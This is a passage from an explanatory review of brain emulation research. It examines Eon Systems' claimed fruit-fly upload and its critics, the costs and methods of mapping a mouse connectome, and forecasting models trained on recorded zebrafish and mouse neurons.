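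Some of the model's errors point to features it lacks. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model could not reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no activity to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The results also depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

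These successes don't necessarily conflict with the worm experiments, in which the connectome predicted responses poorly, because the two tests measured different things. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every measured pair of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied pathways, and they warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Their results are good evidence that wiring and transmitter type can reveal which neurons belong to a pathway, but the model's predictions of activity in the rest of the brain remain largely untested.

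### The 91% and 95% figures

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. Most of the 164 came from the screen, in which few cell types had any effect on the rostrum. Always predicting "no movement" would have been 87% accurate on the screen. On the other predictions, the model was 84% accurate.

In March 2026, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches the 2024 result, which describes a model without a body, and most of the predictions behind that result concern a single movement of the mouthparts. It does not measure how closely Eon's virtual fly behaves like a real one.

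In *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross gave a different number, writing that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The most likely source is the screen, where the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types (95%), but he may have meant something else.

### How Eon's virtual fly works

In Eon's video, a fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana. It stops to groom as virtual dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after Andregg's announcement, describes a loop with four steps:

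1. The software translates events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. Food touching the legs or proboscis activates sugar-sensing neurons, and dust activates the touch neurons of the antennae.
2. The brain model, taken from Shiu and colleagues, calculates how that activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
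4. Controllers turn these signals into joint movements, and a physics engine moves the body for 15 milliseconds. The new position determines what the fly senses next.

The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon used slightly modified versions of the model's walking controllers, which had learned to imitate walking flies. Eon describes the method as imitation learning, but according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon used reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for success. Either way, the leg movements come from training and not from the connectome.

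Vision comes from a second brain model, which Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024. It covers 64 types of visual neuron, and its connections follow the connectome. They trained the remaining parameters on a visual task and found that the network could predict the activity of real neurons throughout the fly's motion-detecting system. Shiu and colleagues, by contrast, did not train their model. They count one free parameter in it, compared with 734 in one task-trained model.

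Eon feeds the visual model's output into the matching neurons of the main brain model. Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on the fly's behavior. Yet according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the glowing neurons beside the fly in the video show the visual model.

| Part of the demonstration | What determined it |
|---|---|
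| Which neurons respond to sugar or dust, and whether the signal reaches an output neuron | Connectome, predicted transmitters and one fitted weight |
| How strongly a virtual stimulus drives the sensory neurons | Eon's choice |
| Which output neurons act as commands | Eon's choice, based on experiments with real flies |
| How much a neuron's firing changes speed or direction | Eon's choice |
| How the legs move | Trained controllers |
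| Visual activity | A separate trained model |

In Eon's virtual fly, the connectome links a few stimuli to a few commands. Shiu and colleagues had already simulated those links for feeding and grooming. Eon added the closed loop, in which the fly's movements change its sensory input.

### The dispute over "uploading"

Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal" and later told a reporter that he thought it was conscious in a limited sense. Wissner-Gross wrote that viewers were seeing a copy of a biological brain making a body move, not "an animation". Clark (2026) forwarded this passage to a mailing list in *The First whole-brain emulation*. Eon's technical account is much more careful. It acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hunger, hormones and other internal states. It also notes that a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, that a 15-millisecond step may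 be too slow for some behaviours, and that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Critics mostly accepted the engineering and objected to the word "upload". The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that the body hides errors in the brain, because a controller that can already produce walking will turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a convincing step. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches that of a living fly. It has a stake in this standard because it is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge around this kind of validation, but its objection follows directly from Eon's description.

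The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point with a thought experiment. If the connectome were replaced with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk), the video would look much the same. This is a strong objection to the video as evidence, but it does not show that the brain model's activity is meaningless, as the essay acknowledges.

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. He said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Afterwards he accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who will one day really upload a fly. The article agrees that "uploaded" was hype but describes the experiment as worth celebrating.

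The Verge collected further objections in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted the virtual fly compared with data from real flies on clearly defined measures. "Also, the fly does not fly," he added. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections, but it has crude estimates of both. The article also points out that the virtual fly combines data from several animals. It therefore could not be an upload of any particular fly, even if every part worked perfectly.

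Andregg replied that he does not consider uploading "a binary concept" and that it has different levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* answers that the 2024 brain model and any other model that uses anatomical wiring would then also count as partial uploads. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, conceded to The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. "Embodied model" is more accurate, because nobody fitted the model to measurements from one living fly.

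Outsiders could not settle the matter by inspecting the software. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that, as of March 2026, Eon had released the code for the brain model, which was essentially public already, but not the code that connected it to the body.

### Publicity and funding

A plausible explanation for the gap between Eon's posts and its technical account is that a young company needs investors, and investors notice headlines. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* guesses that the technical account alone would have reached a few hundred neuroscientists, whereas the claim of an upload reached millions. Bates made a similar remark about hype and fundraising. When asked how long it would take to model the full human connectome, Andregg said that it "really depends on funding".

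None of this proves that Eon exaggerated to raise money. Shiu said the company wanted to show that the work was exciting and no longer science fiction. But whatever Eon intended, every company in the field has a financial incentive to exaggerate, including Eon as it plans to go on to a mouse. The critics mainly fear that funders will give money to whoever makes the boldest claims, then lose patience with the whole field when those claims fail.

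### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after the announcement, a group at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which tests how much a realistic walk reveals about the brain controlling it. The group connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly. eLife published the paper with reviews in August 2026.

The worm model had all 302 neurons, with connection weights based on synapse counts, as in BAAIWorm. The fly's body had 148 sensors measuring the angles and motion of its legs and trunk. The researchers connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies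 and left the worm's connections unchanged.

The chimera walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordinated legs. Worms have no legs, so the walk cannot be evidence that the model captured anything about how a worm's or a fly's brain works. Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour is possible without realistic biology, and that a connectome in such a model may merely supply rich activity for the trained network to use.

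They also say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they did not test one. One reviewer asked for that comparison, and for another with a shuffled worm connectome. The second reviewer noted that a worm's crawling is rhythmic, so the trained network may have used a real biological rhythm. The third doubted that the model was entirely meaningless and asked how anyone could have detected the problem if the mismatch between brain and body had been less obvious. The editors judged the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis.

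In the sphinx experiment, a network learned to interpret the neurons' activity, whereas Eon assigned a meaning to each output neuron by hand and used controllers that had already learned to walk. The sphinx is therefore a good reason to disregard the quality of the virtual fly's walk, but it is weaker evidence about whether the connectome determined when the fly groomed or ate.

Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He may well be right about walking. Feeding would probably be harder for a random network to produce, because MN9 almost never responded to sugar after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights. That comparison somewhat favours the real connectome, though, since the team had tuned W_syn for it and not for the shuffled versions. Eon could settle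 the question by running its fly with shuffled connections and counting how often it still grooms and eats at the right moments, but its published account includes no such test.

Brunton was not a neutral observer. Eon had approached her and her colleague John Tuthill in early 2025 about a collaboration that never happened, and she hurried to finish the study after the video appeared. But her group has published the code, so others can check the result.

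### Connectomes that include the nerve cord

Eon needed trained controllers partly because FlyWire stops at the neck. A real fly's descending neurons lead to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated leg movements. Brunton and colleagues cite two newer maps, both from 2025, that include the cord: a combined brain-and-cord connectome by Bates and colleagues, and a connectome of the entire male central nervous system by Berg and colleagues. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes how biologists have used a male connectome to study vision, taste and social behaviour.

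With a map of the nerve cord, a modeller can follow a command from a descending neuron to the leg motor neurons and see whether the wiring produces steps. In 2025, Pugliese and colleagues, including Brunton and Tuthill, used simulations to identify a circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking. They also activated simulated descending neurons to predict what each one does. Eon considers adding the nerve cord a useful next step for its own fly.

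Even with the nerve cord included, modellers have to work out which muscle or sense organ each of thousands of motor and sensory neurons connects to, and simulated bodies still lack realistic muscles. FlyWire does not show these connections because the original team imaged only the brain. Andregg says that Eon plans to scan both brain and body, which would let it trace the motor neurons to their muscles. That scan would not measure the electrical behaviour of thousands of cell types. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* predicts that doing so will take years of patch-clamp recording and calcium imaging.

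## The mouse: what it costs to map a mammalian brain

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the resolution of single synapses. The largest pieces of mammalian brain mapped at that resolution measure about a cubic millimetre. A US intelligence agency funded the mapping of one of them to improve machine learning.

### MICrONS

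The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) consortium in 2016 to improve learning algorithms by studying the circuits of the cortex. The researchers would record neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, then map the wiring of the same tissue. In 1979 Francis Crick had given almost exactly this task as an example of an impossible request.

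*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a block of tissue that measured 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm in the living animal. The block contains more than 200,000 cells, and software detected 524 million synapses. Before the tissue was cut, a team at Baylor College of Medicine used calcium imaging to record the activity of an estimated 75,909 of its neurons. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos and moving patterns for about 84 minutes in each of 14 scans.

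The recordings and the wiring overlap less than one might expect from these numbers. To combine them, the researchers had to find each recorded cell in the electron microscope images, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed on matches for 29,620, and where experts had also matched a neuron, their match was the same 89% of the time. The team recorded only excitatory neurons, so the inhibitory neurons in the map have no recorded activity. Many axons also enter or leave through the sides of the block, so anyone modeling it would have to guess at the missing input.

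Researchers have already used the data to answer some biological questions. For example, they found that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, and that this holds across layers and visual areas. Others have used the recordings to train models that predict neural responses, as in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

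The mouse dies at the first step, when technicians perfuse its brain with fixative. They then remove the brain and stain it, typically with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible under an electron microscope.

An automated cutting machine then sliced the MICrONS block into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row. Software can often follow an axon across one missing section, but it may lose track of every axon that crosses a long gap.

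Imaging took five electron microscopes about six months and produced two petabytes of data. Software stitched some 95 million image tiles into complete sections and stacked them in order. Neural networks then corrected much of the distortion from cracks and folds by estimating how far each point had shifted between neighbouring sections. Large folds still caused most of the tracing errors.

To trace the cells, another network predicted which neighbouring points belonged to the same cell, and software joined them into three-dimensional shapes. This worked well for dendrites. In a hand-checked sample, 96% of the synapses the software detected were real, and it found 89% of those present.

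Thin axons were much harder. An axon that runs straight through a millimetre of tissue crosses 25,000 sections, and a mistake in any of them can split the reconstructed axon in two or join it to a neighbour. Proofreaders had to make 100 to 1,000 corrections per axon. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 corrections a week, so one axon takes between about a day and two and a half weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a similar estimate of about 40 hours for the local axon of one pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex.

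By September 2024 the map included more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, or 1.7% of the 84,035 neurons in the larger of the map's two parts, where all the proofreading took place. Proofreaders had mostly corrected what particular studies needed. One study needed the complete axons and dendrites of 85 neurons, while another needed only the dendrites of 1,188. An emulation would need the complete axons and dendrites of every neuron, which no biological question has required so far.

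### Better tracing

The most direct way to reduce this labour is better software. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, describes an AI system that Google Research released in 2025. The system divides the images into fragments of neurons and generates many ways to join them. A separate model with a wider field of view then checks whether each assembled shape is plausible for a neuron. The wider view helps because a join can look right up close and still produce a shape that no neuron has.

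The team tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. They calculate that a proofreader could therefore check up to 84 times as much tissue as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain assumed. The images were high quality, however, and Zanichelli and colleagues want the gain confirmed on other datasets and types of microscope.

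Other groups report smaller but useful gains. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that let proofreaders of a male fly's nervous system make 90% of the necessary joins with 20% of the effort. The software also made 200,000 joins that the project could accept without human review, but these raised the completeness of the connections by only 1.3 percentage points. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) reports that one vision model now matches human accuracy at correcting broken neurons and spotting false joins in several species. The model is less accurate on images that differ from its training data, so people would still have to label some examples from each new brain region.

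Better tracing makes an electron microscope map cheaper, but the map still lacks most of the brain's chemistry. This matters more in a mouse than in a worm, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can record single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 mm of a living mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million neurons at once, so modellers would need molecular data to work out how most of them behave.

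### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy can supply some of those molecular data. *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues* (2025) describes the basic method. Technicians fix the tissue, attach its molecules or fluorescent labels to a gel, and break down the structures that would resist stretching. When they add water, the gel swells to four or five times its original size in every direction and carries the labels with it. An ordinary light microscope can then distinguish features that were originally about 70 nanometres apart, which would otherwise blur together.

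A resolution of 70 nanometres is too coarse to trace the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) introduced LICONN, which repeats the expansion until the tissue is about 16 times its original width. The researchers stained all the protein in a piece of mouse cortex and imaged it with a standard light microscope at an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Tracing software made for electron microscopy, followed by human proofreading, reconstructed the neurons about as accurately as it does from electron microscope images.

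LICONN can also label chosen molecules in the same tissue. The researchers labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and another that reveals gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell. Gap junctions are hard to see in electron micrographs. But LICONN shows only the molecules researchers choose to label, and experiments with related methods have so far labelled only about 20 proteins in one sample.

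Speed is the other limitation. LICONN imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 390 years to image a mouse brain, which the method would expand to roughly two litres of gel. ExA-SPIM, a faster light microscope that costs at most about $250,000, can image a whole mouse brain, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. Its resolution is much too coarse to trace every neuron, but its developers are working on a lens that could bring it closer to what that requires.

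### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, tries to make tracing errors less damaging. In its PRISM method, viruses carry the genes for 18 distinguishable proteins into a living brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. After the animal dies, technicians expand the tissue fivefold and stain it in several rounds to read the combinations. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing.

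Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with single-colour labelling, and let the software reconnect fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

Eighteen proteins that are each either present or absent give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. In a mouse brain, about 270 neurons on average would share each combination, so the software would still have to use their positions to tell them apart. More proteins would solve this, but getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. A virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, leaving the rest without barcodes. The cells must also be alive to make the proteins, so the method can't be used on a brain that is already dead.

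The table compares the largest demonstrations. PATHFINDER is not listed because it is software for images that already exist.

| Method | Tissue mapped | Share of a mouse brain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy (MICrONS) | about 1 mm³ | 1 in 500 | Most molecules, gap junctions |
| Protein barcodes (PRISM) | about 0.01 mm³ | 1 in 50,000 | Neurons the viruses miss |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | about 0.001 mm³ | 1 in 500,000 | Molecules nobody has labelled |

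### From billions to $100 million

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

The proofreading budget works out to $100–300 per neuron. This is reasonably consistent with the 40 hours for a pyramidal cell, which would cost about $400 at $10 an hour, because pyramidal cells are among the hardest neurons to trace. The imaging budget looks low because it allows only about $230–340 per hour of microscope time, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues give $1,000–5,000 for advanced electron microscopes. At those rates, imaging alone would cost $0.9–4.4 billion.

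Schons now believes that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER could together produce a complete map in about five years for $100 million. He writes that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, but he doesn't say whether these are hours of computing or of human work. The distinction matters because at that rate a brain of 500 mm³, or 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, would take about 7.4 million hours.

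| If the rate refers to | Total for one mouse brain | To finish in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computer time | 850 machine-years | 170 machines |
| Human time (2,000 hours a year) | 3,700 person-years | 740 full-time proofreaders |

The rate almost certainly refers to human time. It is exactly 84 times the old rate of 800 cubic micrometres an hour, and 84 is the improvement that Januszewski and colleagues report over earlier estimates. At the old rate, a mouse brain would take 625 million hours, so Wellcome's $7–21 billion works out to $11–34 an hour, a believable wage for proofreaders.

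If the gain holds for the whole brain, proofreading would cost $83–250 million at the same wages. Adding Wellcome's figure for electron microscopy brings the total to about $280–550 million, several times what Schons suggests.

His figure therefore depends on cheaper imaging. In a post about PRISM, E11 Bio (2024) claimed that light microscopes and expanded tissue could match the resolution and throughput of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. That would reduce the cost of imaging to $20–30 million and the total to about $100–280 million. E11 Bio itself predicted that the cost of mapping a whole brain would fall at least 100-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate to roughly $70–210 million.

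So $100 million, the bottom of the range, is possible in theory. It would require PATHFINDER to perform as well on expanded tissue as it did on electron microscope images, and E11 Bio's forecast for its own technology to hold for a volume 50,000 times larger than its pilot. The calculation also leaves out computing, data storage and failed samples, though barcodes might eliminate much of the remaining proofreading. A few hundred million dollars seems a safer estimate for now, which is still less than a tenth of Wellcome's.

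These figures are for one mouse. Experience changes the brain's wiring, so a study of how mice store memories would need maps of several animals.

### Scaling to a human brain

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a human brain at about 1.2 million mm³, or 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. The table multiplies the imaging time for a mouse brain by this ratio, assuming the same resolution for both species, microscopes that run day and night, and no lost tissue.

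| Basis for the estimate | Mouse (instrument-years) | Human (instrument-years) |
|---|---|---|
| MICrONS microscopes at their actual pace | 1,300 | 3.2 million |
| LICONN's light microscope at its actual pace | 390 | 940,000 |
| Wellcome: 20 electron microscopes for five years | 100 | 240,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues: 20 of the fastest electron microscopes for four years | 80 | 190,000 |

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. The estimate in the last row assumes that each microscope captures an average of 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues consider realistic. At the bottom of the range, scanning would take twice as long. Even at the top rate, scanning a human brain in ten years would require about 19,000 of these microscopes. A laboratory with 100 would need each to run 190 times faster to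 finish in the same time.

Proofreading a human brain map at PATHFINDER's rate would take about 18 billion hours, or nine million person-years. Mapping a human brain is therefore infeasible unless software does practically all the proofreading.

Data storage is a smaller problem. Images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of storage worldwide in 2025. But one compression method has shrunk electron microscope data 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues think large data centres could handle the flow of images if a project had enough money.

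The largest human sample so far, from the temporal cortex of an epilepsy patient, is about a cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain. Software detected about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, but the original release included only 104 proofread cells.

An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single instrument could finish in a little over two years. The target resolution of 300 nanometres would be enough to map the distribution of cells and the long connections between regions, but not to show individual synapses.

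### Who pays for mouse maps, and why

The largest public programme for this work is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started in 2023. It planned to spend $150 million over five years on 11 projects to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. Schons estimates that the same sum could instead pay for a complete map of the mouse brain.

Two of its projects aim to map pieces about ten times the size of the MICrONS block. A $33 million project led by Harvard, with Google Research among its partners, set out to map 10 mm³ of the mouse hippocampus. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have affected its funding in early 2025, but as of September 2025 the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support.

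The other project, led by the Allen Institute, received about $6.1 million in its first year to image up to 10 mm³ of a circuit that connects the cortex with deeper regions. The team also plans to match the neurons' shapes to gene expression, which would help modellers assign cell types. The project has five years and two 91-beam microscopes. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 100 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 40 to 50, perhaps because they expect the project's imaging to take only part of its five years.

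NIH also funds further proofreading of the MICrONS data through the Virtual Observatory of the Cortex. Researchers submit requests, and proofreaders correct the neurons those researchers need. This is a sensible way to serve biology, but the parts of the map nobody asks about may stay unfinished.

Google gives a scientific reason for its involvement. In *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, Jain (2024) writes that the brain uses no more power than a dim light bulb yet can do things the largest computers can't, and that explaining this requires more than knowing what each region does. The people who build the tools may have other hopes. Kenneth Hayworth, a co-author of PATHFINDER, is the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation who objected to Eon's claim of an uploaded fly.

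Of these efforts, E11 Bio's comes closest to pursuing brain emulation deliberately. Payne and colleagues list simulating brain function among the uses of a wiring map, along with curing brain disorders and building safer, more human-like AI.

Eon Systems wants to move from its fly to a mouse. For the fly, it could start from a public connectome and a published brain model. Neither exists for the mouse, so Eon would have to pay for a map itself or wait for one of these programmes to grow about 50-fold.

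## Zebrafish and mouse cortex: models trained on recorded neurons

Eon's virtual fly began with a wiring diagram, but other researchers use a method that doesn't need one. They record as many neurons as they can in a living animal, then train a model to predict what those neurons will do next or how they will respond to a film. The model can be quite accurate, but it can predict a neuron's activity without containing whatever caused it.

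### What calcium imaging records

Calcium imaging tracks the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. This signal rises and fades much more slowly than the neuron's voltage, so the recording shows a smoothed version of the activity.

Larval zebrafish suit this method because they are transparent. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the only vertebrates in which researchers can record the activity of single cells throughout the brain. The team's microscope sweeps a thin sheet of laser light through the brain and photographs one plane after another. Each sweep takes 914 milliseconds, during which the fastest zebrafish neurons could fire roughly 100 times. A faster sweep would have reduced sharpness or signal. The laser also harms the tissue, which limited the session to about two hours. The microscope could not reach some cells on the underside of the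 brain.

A mouse's brain is opaque, so recordings cover much less of it. The mouse recordings described below mostly sampled neurons about six times a second and went no deeper than about 0.4 millimetres into the cortex.

### ZAPBench

ZAPBench (the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark) is a public forecasting contest that researchers at Google, Harvard and the Janelia Research Campus built from brain activity recorded in one six-day-old fish. They see prediction as a test of understanding and hope the benchmark will help neuroscience as a similar one helped weather forecasting, but brain emulation was not their stated purpose.

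The team paralysed the fish and recorded the nerve signals to its tail so that a projector could move the scene below the fish whenever it tried to swim. The fish went through nine conditions, including drifting stripes, moving dots, flashes, rotation and darkness. Software picked out 71,721 neurons in the film, or about 70% of the brain's neurons if a larval zebrafish has 100,000.

A model receives either four frames of activity (under four seconds) or 256 frames (about four minutes) and must predict the next 32 frames (about half a minute). It may also use a description of what the fish was shown. Its score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and recorded brightness of each neuron. The team held back part of each of eight conditions and all of the ninth for testing. In the ninth, the left and right halves of the scene turned light or dark.

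Two simple baselines help interpret the scores. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other doesn't use recent activity and instead predicts the neuron's average response to earlier presentations of the same stimulus.

Most models beat the first baseline, but with four frames of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second at predicting activity half a minute ahead. Longer context improved predictions further into the future and made most of the models about equally good. One of the best models was also among the simplest, a network that forecasts each neuron's activity using only that neuron's past. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models make too little use of information from other neurons. This matters for emulation because a brain works through the influence of neurons on one another.

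With short context, the best model was a U-Net, a type of image-processing network, that worked directly on the three-dimensional film. Its lead was largest for the next frame, and in the ninth condition, which was not in its training data, it led only for that frame. Nobody knows how much better a model could do, because some of the brain's activity is random or depends on things the experimenters did not control, such as smells.

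### Forecasting since ZAPBench

Later work has reduced the computing needed to find good forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes how Google applied automated program-writing to the short-context task. *Aster* (2026), which presents another automated system, gives the U-Net's error for the next frame as 0.0182, on a scale where 1 means a doubling of a cell's baseline brightness. It reports that its system found a model with the same error using 190 times less computing.

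Other groups train on older recordings. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02. This figure and the U-Net's measure different things, though they are close, because the paper's model predicts the probability of a spike, inferred from the calcium signal.

In *POCO*, Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained one model on recordings from many zebrafish, mice and worms. They compared its predictions with a baseline that copies each neuron's last value, which is hard to beat over short periods because calcium changes slowly. A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than copying, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

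| Zebrafish recordings | Same network, each signal from its own past | POCO, which also uses the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory, 512 broad patterns of activity | 0.417 | 0.525 |
| First laboratory, single neurons | 0.254 | 0.251 |
| Second laboratory, single neurons | 0.417 | 0.429 |

Information about the rest of the brain clearly helped to predict the broad patterns in the first laboratory's fish, but it made almost no difference to predictions for single neurons. Duan and colleagues write that their model beat every baseline at single-cell resolution, but the simpler network matched or slightly outperformed it on one of the two datasets.

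### A model of the mouse visual cortex

The most accurate model of this kind predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to films. Eric Wang and colleagues describe it in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. A foundation model is trained on a large, varied dataset and then adapted to new tasks. Wang's team recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the shared part of the model on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight of those mice.

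The model has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse saw on the screen, and the second uses the mouse's running and pupil size to estimate its state. The third, a large network called the core, converts both outputs into visual features. The fourth predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the image.

To adapt the model to a new mouse, the team froze the core and trained the other parts on films shown to that mouse. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. With under 30 minutes of data, the median neuron in every new mouse scored above 0.65, while models trained from scratch needed over an hour of data to reach that level. A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for roughly 40% of the variation a perfect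 model could predict.

The adapted models were trained only on films, but they could also predict responses to still images, flashing dots and drifting patterns. Neurons in the visual cortex often respond best to edges at a certain angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the preferred angle in the model was typically within 4 degrees of the one measured in the mouse. This makes the model useful to biologists, who can keep testing the modelled neurons after the animal has died.

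Wang's team also adapted the model to the MICrONS mouse, whose visual cortex other researchers had partly mapped. The paper calls each neuron's 512 feature weights a functional barcode. These barcodes predicted a neuron's visual area with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9%. The cell types tend to lie at different depths, and image noise also varies with depth, so the barcodes might have encoded only depth, but the team found that they carried further information. In a companion study, barcodes helped predict which neurons connect, beyond what their physical closeness would suggest.

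These results show that function and anatomy are related in the cortex. However, the model does not include the anatomy, and its neurons do not send signals to each other.

### Two neurons, many explanations

A small example shows why accurate prediction does not reveal the mechanism. Suppose a stimulus of strength s drives neuron A, and neuron B receives input both from A and directly from the stimulus:

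A = s

B = wA + ds

Here w is the strength of the connection from A to B, and d is the strength of the direct path. Because A always equals s, B equals (w + d)s. If B also equals s in every recording, the recordings show only that w + d = 1. The table gives four of the infinitely many solutions, for a stimulus that makes A fire 10 times a second.

| w (A to B) | d (stimulus to B) | Recorded A | Recorded B | B after silencing A |
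|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| −1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the first row A is the only cause of B's activity, in the third it has no effect, and in the fourth it inhibits B. All four models would get a perfect score on a forecasting benchmark. Silencing A once would distinguish them, but recording for longer or showing stronger stimuli would not.

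Real neurons behave less predictably. If A sometimes fired by chance, B's response would provide some evidence about w, but an unrecorded neuron that drove both could produce the same pattern. The short delay between A and B might also help, but a 914-millisecond frame is too long to show it.

Researchers sometimes treat this problem as minor when they interpret fitted weights. *tension*, a paper about a software package for training networks, fits a network to recordings of 365 neurons from part of a zebrafish's brain. The network closely reproduced the recordings, and the paper suggests analysing its more than 130,000 weights as a proxy for the real ones. But a close fit is only weak evidence that the fitted weights resemble the real ones.

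### What a wiring diagram adds

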